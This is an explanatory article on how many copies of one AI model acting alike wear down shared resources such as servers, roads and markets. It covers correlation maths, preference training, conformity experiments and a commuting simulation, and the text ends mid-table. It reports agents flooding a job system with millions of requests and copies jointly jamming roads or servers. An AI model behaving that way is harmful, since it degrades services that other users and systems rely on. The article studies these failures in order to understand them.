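# Environmental Wear from Many Identical AI Agents Acting the Same Way

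## What environmental wear means and how sameness differs from sheer numbers

An AI agent is a program that observes its environment and acts on it, usually to pursue a goal that a person has set. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) define agents in much this way in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Many agents now run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, inside software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to exchange messages. Copies are agents that run on the same model with the same or nearly the same instructions and tools, and they tend to act alike. In one trial in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name.

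Environmental wear is the loss of capacity, variety or stability in a shared environment when many agents act alike. A shared environment is anything that many agents act on and can degrade for one another, such as a web service, a road, a market, a pool of text or the attention of human reviewers. "Environmental" here refers only to the agents' surroundings, not to the electricity AI systems use or their effects on nature.

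The loss depends on the environment. A server or a road has limited capacity, so copies that all pick the same one at the same moment overload it while the alternatives go underused. A body of text, code or ideas has no such limit, but it can lose variety. If every copy proposes the same plot or the same repair, the thousandth contribution adds almost nothing to the first. In a market, traders who read the same news through the same model tend to buy or sell at the same time, so their orders crowd one side. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on trading signals from language models, cites evidence that order flow became more one-sided in hard-to-assess firms after ChatGPT's public launch. This is consistent with traders relying on common models but doesn't prove that they do.

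In each of these cases, every agent may be acting sensibly. As Reid and colleagues put it, a collection of safe agents need not be a safe collection. But large crowds can also do damage when their members have nothing in common. Too many cars will jam a road no matter who is driving. To blame sameness for a harm, we have to know how much of that harm the numbers alone would have caused.

### The El Farol bar problem

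Economists and computer scientists call a situation a congestion game when an option gets worse as more agents choose it. A well-known example appears in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1994). Each week, 100 people decide separately whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 go. They can't consult one another, and they know only the attendance in past weeks.

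Suppose everyone uses the same forecasting method. If it predicts that 35 people will go to the bar, all 100 go, and if it predicts 75, nobody does. The forecast is wrong both times, and a better method would not help, because the error comes from everyone acting on the same forecast. In *The Costs of Miscoordination*, a commentary on Arthur's paper, Kets concludes that any stable pattern of attendance requires lasting differences among the people.

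Arthur tested the effect of such differences in computer experiments with 100 simulated agents. Each agent received its own random handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and acted on whichever had the best record so far. Average attendance always converged to 60. At any time about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 and the rest predicted fewer, although the particular rules in use kept changing. Arthur pointed out that this balance would fail if every available rule predicted fewer than 60, since all 100 agents would then come every week. He left readers to work out what would happen if all the agents held the same set of rules. With the same rules and the same history, they would agree on the best rule, and all go or all stay at home.

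The argument rules out only a shared rule that is *deterministic*, meaning that it always turns the same information into the same action. Everyone can still follow the rule "go with probability 0.6, and roll your own dice," which brings about 60 people to the bar, give or take five. So agents can share a rule safely enough as long as their actions differ, and much of the practical question about copies is whether their actions will differ.

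### Algorithmic monoculture

The shared forecast at El Farol is bad, but a result from hiring shows that sharing even a very good model can cause problems. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. The older worry was that a shared algorithm would do well in normal times but fail everywhere at once when conditions changed, much as a single disease can wipe out a field of identical plants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions in normal times as well.

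In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the two human evaluators make mistakes independently. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm with two properties. Each firm does best to adopt it whatever its rival does, but the two hires together would be worth more if both firms had kept their human evaluators.

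The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a human evaluator. Under the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own human evaluator, because a fresh evaluation of the remaining candidates is worth more than the second name on a list whose first name has already been hired. Suppose the algorithm then improves until the firm does equally well with either. Two firms using the algorithm now each do as well as a firm with a human evaluator whose rival uses the algorithm. Under the second condition, a firm with a human evaluator would do better if its rival also used one, since a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore gain if they returned to human evaluators together. If the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm strictly prefers to adopt it, but both remain worse off than if they both used human evaluators.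 Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can lengthen everyone's journey.

In one of their examples, total welfare falls by about 4%. In another, each of three firms gets .551 instead of .552. They also describe models of ranking error in which sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and a case with 15 candidates where a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there poses no grave risk to overall welfare. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden take up the main objections to monoculture one by one and argue that critics overstate the case against it.

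So the theorem establishes a possibility, and in hiring perhaps a minor one. Hiring limits the loss, though, because a firm that loses its first choice can take the next candidate and give up only the difference between them, whereas a request that reaches a full server gets nothing.

### What correlation does to the load

Copies seldom act in perfect unison, so it helps to know what partial sameness does. Suppose that N agents each choose a certain server with probability p. On average Np of them will choose it, and this average is the same whether or not they move together. The spread around the average is another matter. Each agent contributes a variance of p(1 − p). Each ordered pair of agents, of which there are N(N − 1), contributes a covariance of ρp(1 − p), where the correlation ρ is 0 if two agents' choices are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The sum is

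Variance of total demand = Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) offers a simple way to picture ρ as the probability that all the agents act as one rather than each deciding separately.

In this example, 100 agents each send one request per round to one of two servers. Each server can handle 60 requests per round, so together they have room for 20 more than the agents send. Each agent is equally likely to pick either server. The last column of the table uses the all-or-nothing picture of ρ.

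| Correlation ρ | Average load per server | Standard deviation | Rounds with an overloaded server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5 | about 3.5% |
| 0.1 | 50 | about 16.5 | about 13% |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | all |

With independent agents, a server's capacity of 60 requests is two standard deviations above its average load, so overloads are rare and small. At ρ = 0.1, which most people would call a weak correlation, the standard deviation more than triples. At ρ = 1, one server receives all 100 requests in every round and turns 40 away, while the other receives none. The average load is 50 in every row, so an operator who looked only at the average would miss these differences.

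Predicting failures requires knowing the pattern of the correlation as well as its size. If the agents never act in complete unison, but a common influence shifts all their probabilities up or down a little from round to round, agents with the same ρ = 0.1 can overload a server in roughly half of all rounds, usually by less each time, even though the standard deviation is still 16.5.

The contrast is starker at larger scale. If everything is multiplied by a hundred, 10,000 agents share two servers with a capacity of 6,000 each. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation is 50 and the spare room above the average is 1,000, so an overload practically never happens. At ρ = 0.1 the standard deviation is about 1,580, and the servers are no safer than before. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) states the general result for majority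 votes, which is that with a fixed positive correlation, the variance of the *average* choice never shrinks below ρp(1 − p), however many agents join. Increasing the number of agents and the capacity together therefore smooths out the load when the agents are independent, but not when they are copies.

The effective number of agents expresses the same thing as a head count. The average of M independent choices has variance p(1 − p)/M. The average of N correlated choices has variance p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives

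Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, trace this correction to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey statistics. For 100 agents at ρ = 0.1, the effective number is about 9, so the load varies as if nine independent customers were each sending about eleven requests in a block. As N grows, the effective number approaches a limit of 1/ρ, here 10. The formula also applies to judgements. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten automated judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21 carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. They warn that this number summarises lost information and does not predict how often a majority of the judges will be right.

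Whether ρ is zero for copies of one model depends on whether it is measured within one fixed situation or across many. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so two copies that receive the same prompt make separate draws from the same probabilities. Their choices in that situation are statistically independent, even if every copy is almost certain to choose the same thing. Bertalanič and Fortuna accordingly treat independent samples as having zero correlation. Across many situations, the copies' choices are correlated because the favoured choice changes for all of them at once. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) treats samples from one model as correlated in this sense, since some questions are hard for all of them and others easy for all.

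### The independent-choice benchmark

One possible test for an alleged case of environmental wear is whether the harm would remain if the same number of agents chose independently, at the same average rates. The expected result under those conditions is the independent-choice benchmark. Any harm that remains under the benchmark comes from numbers, and the amount by which the actual result falls short of it measures the effect of correlation. If 150 agents compete for the 120 places on the two servers, at least 30 must go without, however they choose. With 100 agents, independent choice leaves fewer than one request in a thousand unserved on average, while perfect correlation leaves 40 in a hundred unserved.

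*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) comes close to directly separating the effect of sameness from that of head count. In its experiment, groups of nine agents chose between a simulated server A, with room for six jobs, and a server B, with room for two. In one comparison, the researchers also gave each agent a number without saying how to use it. Either all nine agents in a group saw the same number or each saw a different one, and both conditions used the same numbers overall. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol sent 160 of 216 requests to A when their group shared a number and 158 of 216 when the numbers differed. Groups with a shared number completed 5.12 jobs on average, while groups with different numbers completed 7.25. The groups were the same size and chose A at nearly the same average rate,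 which leaves correlation between the agents' choices within each group to explain the gap.

The plain benchmark can miss losses, however. Without any number, every Sol agent chose A every time. Nine independent agents choosing A at that same 100% rate would do the same, so the benchmark would show no loss. Ezaki and colleagues therefore compare their groups with an optimised independent benchmark, which is the best expected result agents can achieve by choosing independently with one common probability. In this task, the best probability of choosing A is 74%, which gives an expected 7.40 completed jobs. Perfect coordination would complete eight, and sending everyone to A completes six. Concentration on A therefore accounts for 1.40 of the two lost jobs. The other 0.60 is lost because the agents choose without coordinating, and even well-spread independent agents would lose it.

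Sameness can also be harmless. If all n waiting agents choose A, the number of jobs they needlessly leave unfinished is

min{n, h(a + b)} − min{n, ha}

where a and b are the capacities of the two servers and h is the number of rounds left. With nine jobs, capacities of six and two, and one round left, that is 8 − 6 = 2. With six jobs it is zero, because A can take them all, and with nine jobs and two rounds it is zero again. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A every time in all of these settings and lost exactly what the formula predicts. They were equally alike throughout, and it cost them something only where A ran short of room.

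The test also raises doubts about a striking example from another of Anthropic's experiments. Agents managing job queues on a system with limited bandwidth set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic presents this as a failure of conformity, and sameness may well explain why the agents all settled on an aggressive tactic. But the same number of independent agents, sending requests at the same average rate, would have flooded the system too. To show that sameness caused the damage, researchers would have to rerun the experiment with agents whose tactics varied and compare how many jobs got through.

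## Why copies of one model make the same choice

Copies can end up making the same choice in two ways. They may match without any contact, because the same model is responding to the same input. Or they may see what other agents are doing and gradually adopt the majority's choice. Anyone who wants to prevent the damage needs to know which is happening, because cutting off communication between copies does not prevent the first.

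### Copies that never meet

Copies of a model given the same input draw separately from the same probabilities, so an answer with a 60% chance will come from about 18 of 30 copies even if they have no contact. This may fully explain the trial in which 30 agents came online at the same moment to build a game and 18 of them named their branch "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic saw something similar in a writers' workshop, where agents in several separate runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject and agents in one run could not copy a title from another.

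Two more of Anthropic's observations are harder to interpret because the agents could talk to one another, so either shared tendencies or mutual influence could have produced the results. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each build something impressive, over half built either ray tracers, which render images by following rays of light, or compilers that can compile their own code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, all the agents adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to vary more than this, because their backgrounds will give them different contexts and they won't all be Claude models, but it still expects agents in the same situation to act much more alike than people would.

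These are anecdotes, but Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the same thing on a large scale. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that can only be estimated roughly. Once the researchers subtracted a model's average error on each question, the errors of two copies were uncorrelated (between −0.010 and 0.032), as expected from independent draws. Across questions, the correlation was 0.906, because all the copies shared the model's average error on each question. Averaging the estimates of thirty copies therefore reduced a single copy's error by a median of only 1.7%. If the copies had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74–79%.

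In some tasks, copies make the same choice more often when they reason at length before answering, even though a longer chain of reasoning leaves more room for chance. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measured how often two copies in the same role made the same move in versions of matching pennies, a game in which a predictable player loses. In one of the two roles, the theoretically best strategy is a fair coin toss, so copies should agree half the time. Copies of the model Qwen3.8 27B agreed in 60–77% of decisions when they answered immediately and in 99% when they reasoned first.

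*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) suggests how reasoning can lead copies of a model to make the same choice. Groups of four agents had to decide separately whether to take part in an activity, and a group's loss was the squared gap between the fraction taking part and one third. Each prompt included a long, arbitrary identifier. When they reasoned, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved as if they were reading the identifier as a number and taking part if it fell in the lowest third of its range. If every agent has its own identifier, this works like each agent rolling its own die, which was the safe rule at El Farol, but agents that share an identifier are all using the same roll. When all four shared one, 91% of the Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared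 with about 20% if agents had chosen independently at the same average rates. Their losses were more than three times what independent choice would give. Even when the prompt told agents to choose at random and independently of the others, 61% of the Sol groups and 69% of the Gemini groups sharing an identifier were unanimous.

### How training narrows the choice

Training tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers. If the model spread its probability over many answers, identical inputs would do little harm. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses. Many then add preference training, in which the model learns from people's or other models' judgements about which of two answers is better.

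*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect preference training to narrow a model's output. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and a fraction p of raters prefer the first. The standard method assigns each answer a score, and the two scores differ by the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Training then raises the model's expected score, minus a penalty of weight λ for moving away from the original model. At the optimum,

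Odds of the first answer over the second = (p / (1 − p))^(1/λ)

Developers typically set λ between 0.01 and 0.1. If 60% of raters prefer the first answer and λ is 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives that answer 98% of the time. At λ = 0.01, a preference of just 51% has the same effect. Even if people barely care which of two synonyms appears in a sentence, a fully optimised model will almost always use the same one. Real training can stop short of this optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

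*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in actual models. In a prediction market, participants buy shares that pay out if an answer turns out to be right, so the price reflects the crowd's combined estimate. Ten agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, each received $100 and traded on 50 questions, with three rounds per question and a choice between one true answer and one false one. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent working alone.

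The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding agents didn't help. In markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%, and the equivalent number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.41 and 1.48. Most of the correlation must have existed before trading began, rather than arising because agents could see the current price and follow one another. When agents from four model families ran separately, with no market, two copies of the same model still had an average error correlation of 0.68, which again makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

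To find its source, Begin and colleagues compared models before and after Direct Preference Optimization, a common form of preference training. Both versions in each pair come from the same instruction-tuned model.

| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
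| Llama 3 8B, trained at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The correlation rises sharply in all three rows. The Princeton figures are the weakest evidence, since a model with 54.3% accuracy on two-option questions is close to guessing, and guesses don't correlate. The Tulu pairs are good evidence that preference training is one cause. It is not the only one, since a version of Llama 3.1 8B with no fine-tuning already had a correlation of 0.36. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which models may have learned from the same texts. The researchers also tried only one preference-training method.

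The error correlation between copies can rise without the model favouring any new wrong answers. If a model is wrong 30% of the time on half the questions and 70% of the time on the rest, two copies of it have an error correlation of 0.16. If training moves those rates to 2% and 98%, the correlation rises to 0.92, but the model still favours the same answers. The change hardly matters for a majority vote among many copies, because the favoured answer would have won anyway. It is serious when copies choose between two servers, because a mild preference for one server becomes nearly all the copies choosing it.

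Researchers disagree about how much of the narrowing comes from preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found the steepest drop in diversity at this stage. It also cites evidence that the fixed formatting around a chat conversation reduces diversity. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether models converge during preference training or earlier, when they learn to follow instructions.

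Users can partly undo the narrowing by raising the temperature, a setting that makes the draw more random. In tests by Begin and colleagues, raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy, but ten copies were still equivalent to only 1.7 independent forecasters. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped by more than seven percentage points.

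### When it pays to be different

In the studies so far, the copies mostly had no reason to avoid making the same choice. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave some copies a reason in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 16 language models and 301 people in the United States to name something in each of 12 categories, such as cities, colours and diseases. Models were paired with copies of themselves, and people with other people they could not see. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching their partner, and the rest were rewarded for differing. The researchers call similarity without any incentive *primary* monoculture. They use *strategic* monoculture for cases where participants adjust how similar their answers are in response to incentives.

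| How often two partners gave the same answer | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |

When copies were rewarded for choosing differently, they made the same choice less than half as often as they did without a reward. But they still did so in more than a quarter of cases on average, nearly seven times as often as people. The rate varied widely between models, from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B, which hardly reacted to the reward.

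Two strangers have lived in different places and read different things, so they can follow their own inclinations, without any strategy, and rarely make the same choice. Copies of one model lack these differences and have to rely on chance. An agent that picks at random among n answers, with equal odds for each, will match its partner with probability 1/n, whatever the partner does.

The copies had enough answers to choose from. When Ballestero and colleagues asked a model to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, two copies matched only 12% of the time. The models' written reasoning also shows that they often understood the task. When differing was rewarded, they mostly discussed choosing something obscure. That strategy is less useful against a copy, which may search for an obscure city the same way and find the same one. Telling a model that its partner was an identical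 copy reduced agreement by only two percentage points, and even at the highest temperature settings, copies gave the same answer more often than people did. These answers date from November 2025, but the copies that agreed 99% of the time at matching pennies ran on a newer model.

### Could easy and hard questions explain the agreement?

Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when the forecasters have nothing in common. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, and everyone gets them right 95% of the time, while everyone gets the hard half right 45% of the time. If two strangers answer independently, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.3 because both do worse on the hard questions.

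Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed two large collections of multiple-choice results, one covering 72 language models and the other 451. Earlier researchers had used these results to argue that different models agree too much. The reanalysis used a statistical model that gave each question its own difficulty. This change alone shrank most of the excess agreement and turned some of it slightly negative.

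A second experiment complicates this apparently strong argument against monoculture. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models no longer seemed unusually similar. The similarity reappeared as they added models from other companies. If a family of models shares a blind spot and only that family is tested, the questions in the blind spot look hard. The researchers also proved that any pattern of agreement can pass for independent choice if the description of the questions is rich enough.

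A correlation on its own therefore can't show that copies make the same errors because they are the same model. It helps to compare copies with different models on the same questions. Begin and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.68 between copies and 0.40 between different models. Fortuna and Bertalanič found 0.91 and 0.59. Questions that are hard for every model would raise both numbers in each pair, so difficulty can't easily explain the gap between them, though it could explain much of the correlation between different models. The naming experiment avoids this problem, because no colour is a harder answer than another, and people given the same request agreed far less often than copies did.

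If 100 agents all choose one server because it is obviously better, a mixture of different models would probably choose it too. Replacing some of the copies with other models helps only to the extent that the agreement comes from the model itself.

### Copies that influence one another

Agents that can see one another's choices may choose more alike than their shared model alone would make them. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied this in a minimal setting in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in August 2026). They gave each agent in a group one of two options at random, then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it what all the others currently favoured and asked it to choose again. Neither option was better, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree. In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4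 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while agents running on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

Nearly all the models followed the same curve. Let m be the share of agents favouring the first option minus the share favouring the second, so that m runs from −1 to 1. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is

P(m) = ½ (1 + tanh(βm))

where β is the *majority force*, a measure of how strongly the agent follows the majority. At β = 0 it ignores the others and tosses a coin. Suppose that 75% of a group favours the first option, which makes m equal to 0.5. At β = 1, the next agent picks that option with a probability of 73%, and the majority slowly erodes. At β = 3 the probability is 95%, and the majority grows. The same equation describes how atoms in a magnet line up with one another.

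A lasting majority needs a β above 1, and unanimity needs a higher one. Even when a group agrees almost completely, each agent has a small chance of dissenting, roughly e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N·e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one only when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β also weakened as the group grew, so each had a group size beyond which unanimity became practically unreachable. This limit was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached their limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. The limit rose steeply with a model's score on a general knowledge test. If that trend continues, much larger groups could reach unanimity with current models, but these experiments tested only models that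 are now old. The agents also had nothing at stake. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says the results show "a basic ingredient" of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

When neither option has an advantage, chance decides which one wins, so two separate groups of copies can settle on different options. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that chance can lose its influence as groups grow. Their agents met in random pairs, and each chose one of two words. Both agents gained 100 points if their words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. They remembered only their last five encounters and never saw the group as a whole. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had already used the same game in *Emergent social conventions and collective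 bias in LLM populations* to show that such groups develop shared conventions and can favour one word even if their members start out neutral.

To study groups too large to run directly, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated populations from those probabilities. Single copies of GPT-4o were close to neutral between one pair of words, "White" and "African". But groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs that reached agreement, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98%, and groups of 1,000 in practically all. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so a slight bias in how the model responds to its recent encounters decides the outcome instead.

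That bias can be the opposite of a single copy's preference. A single copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". Testing only one agent or one group size would therefore have given the wrong answer about other sizes. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For two of the eleven word pairs, large Llama groups never settled on one word.

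Larger groups struggled to agree in one study and became entirely predictable in the other, but the agents had different information. De Marzo and colleagues showed each agent the whole group, while Flint and colleagues let each agent see only its partners. Flint and colleagues' result is troubling for anyone who hopes to keep copies from making the same choice by dividing them into groups. Large groups with no contact between them would all drift to the same word because their agents run on the same model.

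Outside the laboratory, both kinds of sameness appear together. In June 2026 thousands of short-lived AI agents left notes for one another on a small public wiki, and the public record of their edits includes what each agent could have seen before it wrote. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, used it to separate copying from habit. They looked at 17 cases in which agents could write the same thing in two ways, such as "1,234" or "1234". If a fraction s of the uses already on a page took the first form, the chance that a newcomer would use it was close to

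a + (1 − a − b)s

Here a and b are the chances that the agent writes the first or the second form out of habit, whatever is on the page. Their sum averaged 0.09 for terms that agents had coined on the wiki, 0.23 for near-synonyms and 0.28 for typography and style, and the rest was copying. The record doesn't show what the agents read, so the evidence for copying is a close statistical fit, not an experiment.

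The copying was also weaker than a strong pull toward the majority would produce. An agent that only matches the mix it sees will, on average, keep a 70% majority at 70%, so the wiki never became uniform. Each page was fairly consistent, but pages differed because newcomers mostly followed the page they were writing on. A few early notes could therefore set a page's style for everyone who wrote there later.

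## How identical choices overload limited capacity

Traffic is a convenient test of what sameness does to limited capacity, because the damage comes out in minutes. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, simulated a daily commute by 50 copies of one model. Two identical roads join a suburb to a business district. If n of the N drivers take a road, everyone on it needs

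Travel time = 20 + 80n/N minutes

A trip takes about 20 minutes on a nearly empty road, 60 on a road with half the drivers, and 100 on a road with all of them. The best arrangement is 25 drivers on each road. If every driver chose a road by tossing a coin, the average trip would take 60.8 minutes, so drivers can come within a minute of the best result without coordinating.

The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning turned off. Each morning an agent received the rules, the roads it had taken and its travel times over the previous five days, a phrase about how much it minded delays, and a traffic broadcast. The prompt also included an instruction to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. The simulation assigned roads at random on the first day, and the agents then chose for themselves until day 60. Their prompts were nearly identical,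 but each agent had its own history.

### Four broadcasts

Ezaki and colleagues compared four versions of the broadcast, with ten runs of each.

| Daily broadcast | Average trip | Agents changing roads each day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | 99% |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 minutes | 66% |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 minutes | 71% |
| The same tip plus a warning | 95 minutes | 7% |

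Without a broadcast, the agents still moved together, because those on the slower road had all just experienced the same delay. On day 2 of one run, 29 agents took one road and 21 took the other. All 29 then left the slower road while 19 of the other 21 stayed, which produced a split of 2 to 48. After that, almost every agent changed roads every day, and the jam moved with them. Ezaki and colleagues saw the same behavior in their two-server experiment when they showed 16 agents how many requests each server had received. All 16 chose the larger server, the ten it rejected all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all moved back.

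Giving the agents the previous day's travel times reduced the swings, and adding a simple tip reduced them further. The jam returned when the tip included one more sentence, which warned that many drivers would probably see the same information and switch to the recommended road, which might then become congested. About 96% of the agents took the other road, which had been jammed the day before, and most of them did so every day. In each of the ten matched pairs of runs, the warning lengthened the average trip by 27 to 32 minutes.

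### Why nobody left the jam

Suppose 47 agents are on one road and three are on the other. Each of the 47 needs 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. If one of them switched and nobody else moved, the other road would carry four agents and take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, so that agent would save almost 69 minutes.

A split is an equilibrium if no driver can save time by switching alone. An even split of 25 drivers on each road is an equilibrium, because a driver who switches needs 61.6 minutes instead of 60. The 47 to 3 split is far from one, since every agent on the crowded road has a strong reason to leave. An agent that left would also shorten the trip for the 46 others on its old road. Overuse of a shared resource usually comes from people pursuing their own interests, but these agents made their own trips longer.

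The jam lasted because each morning's broadcast named the nearly empty road and predicted a rush towards it. The agents stayed away to avoid the rush, so the road remained empty and the next morning's broadcast was the same. When Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten runs to day 100, the jam persisted in every run, and trips in the last 40 days averaged 96 minutes. Of the 2,750 one-sentence explanations agents gave in one run, 89% mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. This fits the account above, although such explanations are weak evidence about what happens inside a model.

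If all 50 agents had seen through the warning in the same way, they would all have taken the empty road and jammed that one instead. Something close to this happened when the researchers replaced the tip and warning with plain travel times on day 31. That morning, 96–100% of agents chose the road that had been nearly empty, and the average trip still took 94–100 minutes. The swings then shrank, and trips averaged 67–74 minutes over days 36 to 50. The reverse change, from travel times to the tip and warning, had an immediate effect. On the first morning, no agent in any of the five runs took the recommended road.

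The agents learned surprisingly little from experience. In groups of 20, agents under the warning changed roads after only 3% of slow days, and the few that had reached the fast road always went back the next day. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning cut the average trip from 95 to 86 minutes. Even then, only 13% of agents took the recommended road, although the figures typically showed a trip of about 30 minutes there and 90 on the other. Adding the same figures to the tip without the warning raised the average trip from 64 to 80 minutes, because 82% of agents now took the recommended road.

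### Steady bias and daily variation

A little algebra separates two ways in which a population can waste road space. Let p be the share of drivers on one of the roads. The average trip that day takes

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

Now let f be the share of drivers who take whichever road was less crowded the day before. Since f equals either p or 1 − p, it is the same distance from one half, and it can replace p in the formula. The average of a squared distance equals the square of the average distance plus the variance, so over many days

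Average trip = 60 + 160 × [(average f − ½)² + variance of f]

The first term in the brackets measures a lasting tendency to follow or avoid the road that was emptier yesterday. The second measures how much that tendency varies from day to day. Multiplying each term by 160 gives the minutes lost to it.

| Daily broadcast | Average f | Cost of steady bias | Cost of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 34 minutes | 0.1 minutes |
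| Travel times | 0.69 | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Tip | 0.54 | 0.4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Tip plus warning | 0.04 | 34 minutes | 0.2 minutes |

Both jams formed because nearly everyone chose the same road. With no report, nearly everyone took the road that had been emptier the day before, so the jam changed roads every day. The warning made nearly everyone avoid that road, so the jam never moved.

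The independent-choice benchmark gives different results for the two jams. With no report, each agent used each road on about half the days. Independent agents with those average rates would need 60.8 minutes, so about 35 minutes of the delay counts as the effect of correlation. With the warning, each agent used one particular road about 96% of the time. Fifty independent agents with the same rates would need about 94 minutes, so this benchmark shows almost no loss. The optimised independent benchmark is 60.8 minutes in both cases and shows a loss in both jams.

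Even the tip, the best of the four broadcasts, left the copies' choices somewhat correlated. Variation added 4 minutes, compared with the 0.8 minutes it would add if the copies chose by independent coin tosses. By the formula for the effective number of agents, the 50 copies varied from day to day about as much as nine or ten independent drivers would.

### How far the result depends on the model and the wording

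Ezaki and colleagues repeated the comparison between the tip and the warning with other models and reasoning settings. The figures below are means or medians over five to ten runs.

| Model and setting | Tip | Tip plus warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 64.4 minutes | 94.8 minutes |
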